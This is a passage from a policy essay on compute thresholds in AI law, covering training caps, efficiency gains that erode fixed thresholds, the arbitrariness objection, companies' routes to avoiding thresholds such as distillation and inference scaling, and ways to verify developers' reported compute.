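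This reply answers part of the objection, since a cap would preserve today's benefits, but the main loss would be the benefits of models that nobody has trained yet. The exemption for narrow domains would also bring back the official discretion that a cap is supposed to remove, because someone would have to decide which domains were narrow and safe. Biological models would be hard to classify because the ability that helps design a vaccine might also help design a pathogen.

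A low ceiling could also leave customers with worse products over time. If Quillback wanted to replace a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations with one of the same size that was harder to misuse, a ceiling of 10^24 would forbid the replacement, and customers would keep using the old model. Companies that had trained large models before the deadline would keep an advantage, because newcomers could not lawfully train at the same scale. An exemption for replacements could help, but only if inspectors could confirm that the new model was no more capable than the old one.

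### Training in other countries

One objection to a compute cap is that companies may train elsewhere if only one government imposes it. This objection is very strong against a cap in a single American state. If New York banned training runs above 10^26 operations in the state, a developer could rent chips in Texas, and New York would lose the business and gain little safety.

A national cap is harder to avoid, especially in a country with as many chips and AI companies as the United States, but other governments would be free to continue. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Trump describes AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even Barnett, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI, accepts that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

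Casar answered that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address the worry about China.

Two of the bills also address AI development outside the United States. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. After the pause, foreign companies would need federal authorisation to distribute advanced models in the United States, so a developer that moved abroad would not have unrestricted access to American customers. S. 4214 goes further and would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

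These measures would reduce displacement, though none would stop a foreign government from training models for its army on chips it already had. An export ban might even encourage that government to produce more chips of its own. The international proposals would avoid much of the problem by applying the ceiling to rivals at the same time, but only if the rivals sign and each state can check that the others are complying. The findings in S. 4214 suggest that some opponents of a unilateral pause might accept a joint one. They cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms.

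### A ceiling that has to keep falling

A cap meant to block a certain level of capability has to fall over time, because better methods let developers reach that level with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. Even at the lowest rate, a cap set at 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 10^24 after two years to keep blocking the same level of capability.

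Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, guided by a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, the panel would lower the limit. The tests would only have to show that training had become more efficient, not identify a dangerous ability. This is a sensible use of tests that are too unreliable to serve as the trigger themselves, but the panel would still need a safety margin. It would also have to make unpopular decisions, because a company might design a run of 8 × 10^24 operations to comply with a limit of 10^25 and find shortly before starting that the run had become illegal.

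Lowering the compute limit eventually stops working as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a run of 10^24 operations can produce a dangerous model today, and the 16-chip cluster is exempt from monitoring because it would need five years to finish the run. If training becomes a hundred times more efficient, the same model takes only 10^22 operations, and the exempt cluster can produce it in 18 days. That hundredfold gain would take a little over four years if efficiency tripled each year, or less than 14 months at the highest rate Barnett cites. States would then have to monitor much smaller clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that finding hidden chips would become unworkable before the other parts of the regime failed.

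Barnett proposes restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient or more capable. He thinks some such restrictions would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. One way to enforce them would be to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He warns that enforcement may be difficult, although it could help that relatively few people can currently advance the most capable systems. Tracking researchers would become much less effective if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

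A lasting cap on training compute would also require limits on research, which would make it a much larger intervention than a compute limit alone. A compute limit affects a small group of companies with tens of thousands of chips, whereas research limits would affect universities, scientific publishing and the freedom of individual scientists, and would probably face First Amendment challenges in the United States. A pause of a few months could work without research limits. The Sanders-Casar pause might last longer, since its sponsors tied its end to the staffing of a department that doesn't yet exist.

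## The objection that the number is arbitrary

In July 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the threshold in California's SB 53 "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk". Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, quote this and Anthropic's milder view that 10^26 operations is "an acceptable starting point", even if the law may miss some powerful models. People who call the number arbitrary may mean that any line separates models that are nearly the same, that operations are a poor measure of danger, or that a fixed number goes out of date. Comparing the threshold to a speed limit, which also separates nearly identical cases, answers the first objection but does little to answer the other two.

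### Nearly identical models on either side of the line

Suppose two companies train models with the same design and the same kind of data, one with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the other with 1.01 × 10^26. The second company used 2% more compute, or about three extra days on a cluster that takes 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. The two models would probably perform about the same on tests. But only the second counts as a frontier model under California and New York law, and only its developer has to publish a transparency report.

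Most legal thresholds are similarly arbitrary. A driver breaks a 50 km/h limit at 51 but not at 49. Bommasani and colleagues give other examples in the expert report that Governor Newsom requested. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets count as systemically important and face closer supervision. Children's products may contain up to 100 parts per million of lead. Businesses with more than ten employees must keep certain injury records. In each case the duty starts at a fixed point even though the risk rises gradually. Legislators accept this because judging every case separately would cost more and leave people unsure of their duties. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who think operations are the wrong measure, want some clear line, because they expect a qualitative test with many parts to discourage innovation.

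But the comparison with speed limits doesn't explain why the line is at 10^26 rather than 10^25 or 10^27. Legislatures can use records of accidents at different speeds to set a speed limit, but no comparable records exist for training compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in any of the policies that use them. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, in effect since January 2025, adds more thresholds. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, investors must report certain deals involving models above 10^23 operations. The rule prohibits certain deals above 10^25, or above 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

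Heim and Koessler offer a partial rationale by setting the number relative to the leading models. In mid-2024 they placed frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and models beyond the frontier between 10^26 and 10^27. A government that wanted to examine the best existing models would therefore have chosen 10^25, as the EU did, and one worried only about the next generation would have chosen 10^26. This explains the order of magnitude but not the exact figure. A threshold of 7 × 10^25 would have served California about as well, but legislators presumably preferred a round number.

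Heim and Koessler also think that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. The Treasury rule follows this pattern, with reporting at 10^23 and prohibition at 10^25. The EU and California together reverse it. European duties to test models and reduce their risks start at 10^25, while California's lighter duties, mostly to publish, start at 10^26. It is hard to believe that both numbers reflect the same judgement about where danger begins, though nobody coordinated the two laws and neither contradicts itself.

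### Operations as a measure of danger

Newsom made a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, and Hooker makes it in much more detail. She argues that compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

As part of her evidence, Hooker notes that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, better training methods and techniques that developers apply after the main training run, many of which add few or no operations.

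These examples are based on parameter counts, but the legal thresholds are based on operations, which also depend on the amount of training data. Some of the small models on the leaderboard may have taken more compute to train than their size suggests. The leaderboard still supports Hooker's broader point that a given amount of compute yields more capability each year.

Hooker's objection about prediction is more serious. Scaling laws relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, but a regulator needs to know when a model will be able to help with a cyberattack or a weapon. She notes that researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, and that practical abilities don't follow them consistently. Skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. If nobody can predict the scale at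 which a dangerous ability will appear, regulators can't show that 10^26 is the right point to begin scrutiny. Some harms that do grow with size, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, already occur in models far below 10^25.

Hooker also compares two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. Both fall on the same side of the threshold, although the one with safety training is less dangerous. This objection is weaker against laws that use compute to decide which models need examination, because an examiner would want to check whether the safety training worked and whether someone could remove it.

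#### Biological models and GPT-5

Specialised biological models clearly show that training compute can be a poor measure of danger. Hooker reports that one of them, xTrimoPGLM, used six times the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in President Biden's revoked order, but did not appear decidedly riskier than earlier models. Its total of about 6 × 10^23 operations is still less than 1/150 of the threshold in California and New York.

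Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds for general-purpose models, are unsure whether they make sense in biology. Specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on data quality, and their scaling laws are not well established. A threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover many laboratories. Lowering the thresholds in existing laws would not be enough to cover them. The EU's rules and SB 53 apply only to models with general abilities, so a tool that only predicts protein structures falls outside both, whatever its training compute.

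A general-purpose model can also be more capable than one trained with more compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, the company's previous large model, but going by outside estimates, it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI has published neither figure. If GPT-5 took 7 × 10^25 operations, GPT-4.5 would be a frontier model under SB 53 and GPT-5 would not. OpenAI would still be a large frontier developer because of GPT-4.5 and would have to publish a safety framework, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for GPT-5.

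One likely reason for such reversals is post-training. Heim and Koessler cite research that found post-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. In 2024 it usually added only about 1% to a model's training operations. A model trained with 10^25 operations and excellent post-training could therefore match one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations and no post-training. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. They also expected that post-training would not let models skip several generations of scaling. GPT-5 is consistent with that, because its training compute probably differs from GPT-4.5's by much less than several generations' worth. Training compute seems to be a good guide to which of two models is more capable when they differ a hundredfold in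 compute, but a poor one when they differ by a factor of two or three.

#### The defence of compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that she identifies relevant problems, but they think her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. They defend compute only as a first filter, to be followed by closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does. A first check has to be easy to carry out and available early, but it doesn't have to be precise.

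They also think that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Rules on hiring should address employers' use of AI to reject job applicants unfairly, and rules against developers' misuse of copyrighted books should cover small models as well as large ones. On this view, a compute threshold is one part of a larger body of law, and critics shouldn't expect it to cover every harmful system.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argues that new dangers would probably appear first in the largest models. Smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 weakens this argument only slightly, because it was still a very large model. The argument supports using a threshold for early warning of new abilities, but not for finding every model that has a known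 ability.

The filter defence has a gap because later tests can correct only one kind of mistake. A regulator can examine a harmless model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and relax the requirements, but nobody examines a dangerous model that took 5 × 10^24. EU law can correct both mistakes, since a developer can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model. In California and New York, a company can't escape its duties by proving that its model is weak, and officials can't add a smaller model even if tests show that it is dangerous. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore fits the European law much better than the two state laws, in which compute is the only test of whether a model counts as a frontier model.

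Bommasani and colleagues came to a similar view before SB 53 passed. They advised policymakers not to use training compute alone, and said that "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as an initial filter. They note that compute can be measured by fairly authoritative methods and is known before training. But they also point out that different kinds of model need very different amounts of it, that better algorithms may force frequent updates to the threshold, and that the number of operations does not measure how widely people use a model. They add that distillation complicates the count and that developers are shifting compute from training to running their models, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a threat to the whole approach.

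The report's draft drew more than 60 responses. Of those that addressed compute thresholds, some considered them necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but all acknowledged significant flaws. SB 53 follows the report's advice only in part. It combines compute with a developer's revenue, which is a measure of whether the company can afford the duties rather than of how dangerous its models are.

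### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today to acquire some dangerous ability. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the same ability will take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations in three years, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, it will take about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, not much more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

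Ho and colleagues made a widely cited estimate of the actual rate in a 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. An earlier study of image classifiers found a halving time of 9 months, with an even wider interval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds the language-model figure to threefold a year. Barnett collects estimates as high as sixtyfold.

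| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years for an ability that takes 10^26 today | Time until the ability takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (low end of Ho and colleagues' interval) | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 4 years |
| 2.7-fold (their central estimate) | 5.1 × 10^24 | 28 months |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

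The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a given capability from the rise in capability at a given amount of compute. Performance can mean accuracy in predicting text or scores on practical tests. Estimates based on practical tests can be much higher than those from studies limited to pre-training, because practical tests also measure gains from post-training.

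The gain also depends on the size of the model. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments with very small models, comparable to those trained with 10^15 operations, in which all the tested innovations combined produced only about an eightfold gain over an older design. At 10^16 operations, the gain over the decade could be about twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for hardware. The same innovations produce far larger gains in large models, so a rate measured at one scale may be wrong at another.

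Progress also comes in jumps. In the same analysis, the move from that older design to the transformer, which most current language models use, accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. A ten-year average is therefore a poor guide to any particular three years. Without another improvement as large as the transformer, a threshold will go out of date slowly for a while, but such an improvement could make it obsolete within months. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention a possible candidate, Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If AI systems take over much of the research, such discoveries could also come more often.

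The sixtyfold figure is hard to accept as a lasting rate. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. At sixty times a year, three years of progress would have let a developer match it with about 9 × 10^19 operations, which a single Nvidia A100 could perform in half a week at its rated speed. No developer has reported doing this. The figure may still be right for one ability over a short period. For legislators, it seems safer to plan for twofold to sixfold progress a year, and even a twofold rate would make a threshold noticeably out of date within a few years.

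### How many models exceed the thresholds

The second trend is in the number of models above each line. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI's April 2025 count of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. For May 2026, CSIS reported Epoch figures of three models above 10^26 and around fifteen more above 10^25. Models don't lose training compute, so the total above 10^25 can't have fallen from about 30 to about 18. The later figure probably covers a narrower list, or only models with firmer estimates. It is reasonably certain only that at least 30 models exceed the European threshold and at least three exceed the American one.

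Kumar and Manning forecast these numbers to 2028. They assume that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers use 40% of it, falling to 30% in 2027, to train models for release. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

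| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning ran their method on the years 2020 to 2023, the true counts fell within its intervals. Its median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25, against 24 in Epoch's data. These results are encouraging, although they used most of the same years to build the method. The forecast for 10^26 looks less accurate so far. They expected between three and eleven such models by the end of 2025, and CSIS reported only three known ones five months later. The public figures aren't enough to determine whether developers have become more secretive or have put more of their compute into uses other than larger training runs.

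The forecasts also include models that won't be regulated, because some will be available only in China and others won't be general-purpose. But Epoch's database leaves out models that attract little attention, so Kumar and Manning think their medians are probably too low.

### More models above the line, more danger below it

As developers spend more on training, more models exceed a fixed threshold, but gains in efficiency also allow dangerous models to be trained below it. The 2 × 10^26-operation training run by Quillback, the hypothetical company, exceeds both the European and the American thresholds. Suppose the resulting model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations. If training efficiency triples every year, three years later another company could train a model with the same ability using 7.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Renting the chips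 would cost about $5 million at Heim and Koessler's price, or perhaps $2 million if computation keeps getting cheaper at the usual rate.

Over the same three years, a company that trains a customer-service model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations might increase its training compute fourfold a year to keep up with competitors. It would use 10^26 operations after one year and 1.6 × 10^27 after three. By then it would be a frontier developer in California, although its model might be well behind the most capable models and pose no threat.

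A regulator who responds to either trend makes the other problem worse. Raising the threshold shortens the list of regulated models but leaves out more of the capable small ones. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models in a typical year. Hooker suggests concentrating on the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked by an index of several measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. All three approaches would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But if the largest runs grow fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, the ratio between a threshold tied to the largest run and the compute needed for that ability grows twelvefold a year, or about 1,700-fold in three years.

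Lowering the threshold would extend the law to small developers, and leaving them alone is one of its main attractions. To keep covering the level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today, California would have to lower its threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 operations within three years. Renting that much compute costs about $2.6 million at Heim and Koessler's price, which many start-ups and some universities could afford.

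Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold needs to fall no faster than efficiency improves. It may be able to fall more slowly, because an ability can become less dangerous as society adapts to it. If power companies use Quillback's model to find and fix flaws in their software, a model with the same ability may do little harm three years later. Help with making a pathogen stays dangerous for longer, because vaccines and hospital capacity improve much more slowly than software. No single number can suit both risks, since a threshold that falls quickly enough for biological risks may be needlessly strict for cyberattacks.

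### Changing the number by regulation

Most critics and defenders agree that somebody should be able to update the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as the number. Heim and Koessler recommended that American officials review the threshold in Biden's order at least every couple of months.

Actual procedures are slower. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendation by 1 January 2027. If legislators passed an amendment that autumn and it took effect the following January, as SB 53 did, the new rule would come at least a year after the recommendation. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the ability the department had in mind would by then take a third of the compute, or a sixth if it improved sixfold. The department would therefore have to recommend a number for 2028 using estimates of efficiency that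 vary widely even for the present.

The European Commission has left its threshold at 10^25 since 2024. If the frontier that Heim and Koessler described in mid-2024 rose fourfold a year, it was between about 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 by mid-2026. The EU's threshold was at the lower edge of the frontier in mid-2024 and is now probably well below it, though nobody decided that it should be. Article 51 mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason for changing the number. Heim and Koessler think this may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^25 but don't make a model of that size more dangerous.

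Frequent changes to the threshold also cause problems for companies, which plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which duties will apply. A legislature could give them notice by applying each new number only to runs that begin, say, six months later, but that would delay each update by another six months.

Companies would also lobby an agency that had the power to change the number, and the agency could come to serve them instead of the public. A leading developer might ask for a threshold just high enough to exempt most of its products, or for a lower one that burdened smaller rivals with paperwork its own legal department could easily handle. Officials would find such requests hard to judge, because the companies making them hold the best evidence on training compute and efficiency. No agency appears to have changed an enacted threshold for training duties yet, so this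 danger is still hypothetical. It would remain if legislators set the number, since companies lobby them too, and California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold fivefold before passing the bill.

A formula that updated the threshold automatically would leave less room for delay and lobbying. Hooker gives examples from other fields: the United States adjusts a threshold for exempt consumer credit every year in line with consumer prices, and the EU sets its at-risk-of-poverty line at 60% of median income. These formulas work because they use public statistics. No such statistics exist for training compute, so a state that wanted a formula would first have to make developers report how much they use.

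## The objection that thresholds are easily evaded

A developer can build a powerful model without crossing a compute threshold, so critics say that thresholds are easily evaded. This objection combines three different kinds of conduct. Suppose Quillback, the hypothetical company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, cuts the run to 9 × 10^25. It has lawfully designed its model to stay below the threshold, which is 10^26 in both California and New York. Quillback could instead train the large model and transfer most of its abilities to a small one that the legal definition does not cover. Exploiting this gap is also lawful, but probably not what legislators intended. If Quillback completes the full run, claims to have used 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes none of the required documents, it is concealing the run and breaking the law.

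If developers deliberately keep training runs below the threshold, legislators can respond only by lowering it or adding another trigger. They may reasonably do neither, because a smaller run usually produces a weaker model. Legislators can close a gap in a definition by rewriting it, but no definition will stop concealment, which calls for inspection and penalties. Tax lawyers similarly distinguish lawful avoidance from unlawful evasion, and most of the routes that critics describe are avoidance.

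### Distillation and the clause New York dropped

Distillation trains a small model, called the student, on the answers of a large one, called the teacher. Those answers reflect abilities that took much more compute to develop, but neither the American laws nor the European Commission's guidelines add the teacher's training compute to the student's total.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed that June, would have covered student models whose final training run cost more than $5 million. Suppose Quillback trains its large model and then uses 10^25 operations to train a student. At Heim and Koessler's price, training the student would cost $7 million, so it would have been a frontier model under the June version and subject to its bar on unreasonably risky releases.

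Under the final Act, the student is not a frontier model, because its own training used only a tenth of the threshold compute. Quillback must still publish a safety framework because it trained the teacher, but the framework only has to cover its frontier models. Quillback does not have to publish a transparency report for the student, or report a critical safety incident that involves only the student.

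The dropped clause would have had much less effect on other companies. Suppose a start-up pays for access to Quillback's model, collects its answers and spends $7 million training a student model on them. The student would have met the June definition, but the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The start-up would have had to train 15 such students before the duties applied to it. To cover the start-up sooner, legislators would also have had to lower the spending condition, which would have brought many small companies under the law.

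The definition also applied only to "supervised learning", in which a model learns from worked answers, so a company that used the teacher to score the student's attempts in reinforcement learning could have argued that the clause didn't apply. The teacher had to be a frontier model under the main definition, which probably left out a student of a student. The student had to be smaller and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the bill named no tests. If a student matched its teacher at finding software flaws but was much worse at everything else, a court would have had to decide whether it qualified. Quillback might not have known until after training whether the law covered its student, whereas it can estimate a run's compute in advance.

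According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators removed the clause when they adopted California's definition of a frontier model. The removal doesn't show that anyone thought distilled models were harmless, and California's law has the same gap.

The EU can partly address evasion by distillation, because the Commission can designate a capable distilled model as having systemic risk. New York's regulator has no such power, but it could perhaps use its rulemaking authority to make large frontier developers report which of their smaller models they distilled from frontier models.

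### Building on an existing model

Ansari cites a study by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to obtain leading capabilities below a training threshold. Three of them reuse earlier training: fine-tuning an existing model, taking components from existing models, and expanding a model by adding parameters and training it further. The new model starts with much of what the old one learnt, so if the law counts only the new operations, capability can rise a lot with little increase in the count.

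Both the EU and New York count the earlier training when a company builds on its own model. The loophole arises when the original belongs to another company, because New York then counts only the second company's own compute, and the Commission applies its one-third test. But if the new training exceeds one third and the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, even if the new training alone was far below 10^25.

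This route works only if another company has released a strong model that others can modify. That company may already have its own duties, in which case the public documents describe the base model but not the second company's changes. If the second company removed the safeguards, the documents could omit the most important information.

### Letting the model run for longer

The remaining technique in Pistillo and Villalobos's list leaves a model's parameters and training compute unchanged. A company can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and choose the best one. In a hypothetical example from Ansari, an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass needs only 10^24 in one that works on each problem for much longer.

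A company that saves compute in training this way has to use more on every answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so making 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at a hard problem would use 2 × 10^17 operations. In Ansari's illustration, the company saved 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training, so its model could work on about 500 million hard problems before the extra compute exceeded the saving. A popular service might reach that number fairly quickly, but someone looking for one serious flaw in a power station's software would need only a tiny fraction of it. Using inference to evade a threshold is therefore more worrying for a few dangerous uses than for a mass-market product.

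Legislators could count inference compute, but such a rule would be harder to administer. A large training run has one customer and lasts for months, whereas a cloud company handles huge numbers of small, often automated requests to finished models. Monitoring those requests can also reveal what people ask. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that fifteen have some commercial technology behind them. None is adequate against a technically strong government that runs the model itself. Cloud monitoring also misses people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Barnett notes, however, that if dangerous uses need a lot of inference compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters, which are easier to watch.

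### Splitting the work

Two companies might try to evade a threshold of 10^26 operations by each contributing 6 × 10^25 to one model. New York's law, as enacted (New York State Senate, 2026), defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could treat the two companies as one developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. In the EU, the Commission says that the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider, but that the consortium itself may be. Neither rule helps when the second company works independently of the first.

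Companies could also try to divide their revenue. New York adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same controlling owner. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a frontier model with money from a technology company that has $50 billion in revenue and owns 20% of the start-up. If that stake doesn't give the technology company control, the start-up has only a smaller developer's duties, unless the state can show that the two acted in concert. The investment may have an ordinary commercial purpose, so it would be hard to write a rule that caught only companies trying to avoid the law.

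New York's exemption for universities is a smaller loophole. It covers accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, so Quillback could not claim it by moving its product development to a campus.

Dividing a run among sites, by contrast, doesn't change the legal count. If Quillback uses four data centres that each perform 3 × 10^25 operations on the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, the same as in one building. This technique, called distributed training, mainly helps to conceal a run. It is a particular threat to an international cap that leaves small clusters unmonitored. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though he thinks competent adversaries might defeat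 the last measure.

### Moving abroad

Both the AI Act and New York's law apply to a model offered in their territory, even if the developer trained it elsewhere. If Quillback moved its chips to Dubai but kept its customers in the EU and New York, it would still have duties in both places. The European Commission says a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

A developer can avoid the AI Act by staying out of the EU market, but under the Commission's guidelines, the Act can still apply to its model if another company brings it there. Suppose Quillback clearly excludes any use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it in France. The Commission would treat that company as the model's provider. If Quillback hadn't excluded the EU, Quillback would be the provider.

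The law is harder to enforce against a foreign company that has no office, staff or money in the EU and publishes its model for anyone to download. The duties still apply, but officials may have no way to collect a fine, and they can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A threshold based on revenue or test results would have the same problem.

### Costs, motives and evidence

The two ways to avoid a threshold that take the least technical effort are training a smaller model and distilling a larger one. Training a smaller model puts a company that competes on capability at a disadvantage. Quillback would have to cut its planned compute by more than half to stay below the American threshold, and by 95% to come down to the EU's.

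Distillation takes less compute, but someone has to train the teacher model first. A company that trains its own teacher above 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer, and distillation then exempts only its smaller models. A company that uses a competitor's model can stay outside the American laws altogether, but it depends on access that the competitor may cut off, and its models will usually trail the leading ones.

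The largest developers have little reason to do any of this to avoid the American laws. Halving a $140 million training run to avoid writing documents much like those they already published voluntarily would make no commercial sense. Companies near the EU's threshold have the strongest motive, because crossing it brings heavier duties. A developer that had planned a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could cut it by 10% and lose very little capability.

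There appears to be no documented case of a company keeping a model below a threshold to avoid legal duties, or lying to a regulator about its training compute. Companies do distil models and let them reason for longer, but they have commercial reasons for both, since small models are cheaper to run and longer reasoning improves answers. The apparent drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is weak evidence of avoidance, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before California enacted SB 53.

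The lack of documented cases is weak evidence against avoidance, because the laws are new and few outsiders could detect it. Economists look for tax avoidance by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below a tax threshold. Regulators could do the same with training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but they would need developers' figures for models on both sides of the threshold. Outside estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25.

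### Checking the developers' own figures

Concealment is easier if nobody checks what developers report. In his study of hardware governance, Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and the British arrangements all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

EU officials can still do some checking from documents. A provider's technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, must cover computational resources and energy consumption. A 20-megawatt cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need 145 days to perform 10^26 operations and would use roughly 70 million kilowatt-hours in that time. If a developer reported that much energy but only 9 × 10^24 operations, officials would have good reason to ask how it used the rest of the electricity.

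Ansari rates several technical methods by how close they are to practical use.

| Method | What it could show | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used and for how long | Deployable now | Each provider sees only its own customers, and records leave out companies' own data centres |
| Classifying workloads | Whether a cluster is training AI | Deployable now with cooperative customers, near-term against evasive ones | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
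| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips and for what purpose | Near-term | A customer can divide the work among providers |
| Power monitoring | Where large computing facilities are operating | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Counters on the chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype resists tampering |

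Reporting by cloud companies is probably the most useful addition in the short term. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and flags those who approach a threshold, without looking at their data or code. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If providers flagged customers at 35 million, Quillback could rent 23 million from each of three providers without being flagged. Providers would therefore have to pool their records or report to an authority that combined them. The reports would still not cover a company that owned its data centres.

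In cooperative tests, software that classifies workloads recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate, it would misclassify about 50 of every 1,000 jobs, so a regulator could use the results to decide whom to question but not to prove a violation. The software is less accurate when a customer splits training among providers.

Audits address a different problem. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced S. 10373, which would require large frontier developers to hire an outside verifier each year (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifier would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk matched the evidence. The verifier would see unredacted documents and any other material it reasonably needed, and the company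 could not tie the verifier's pay to the result. From 2029, verifiers would need state accreditation.

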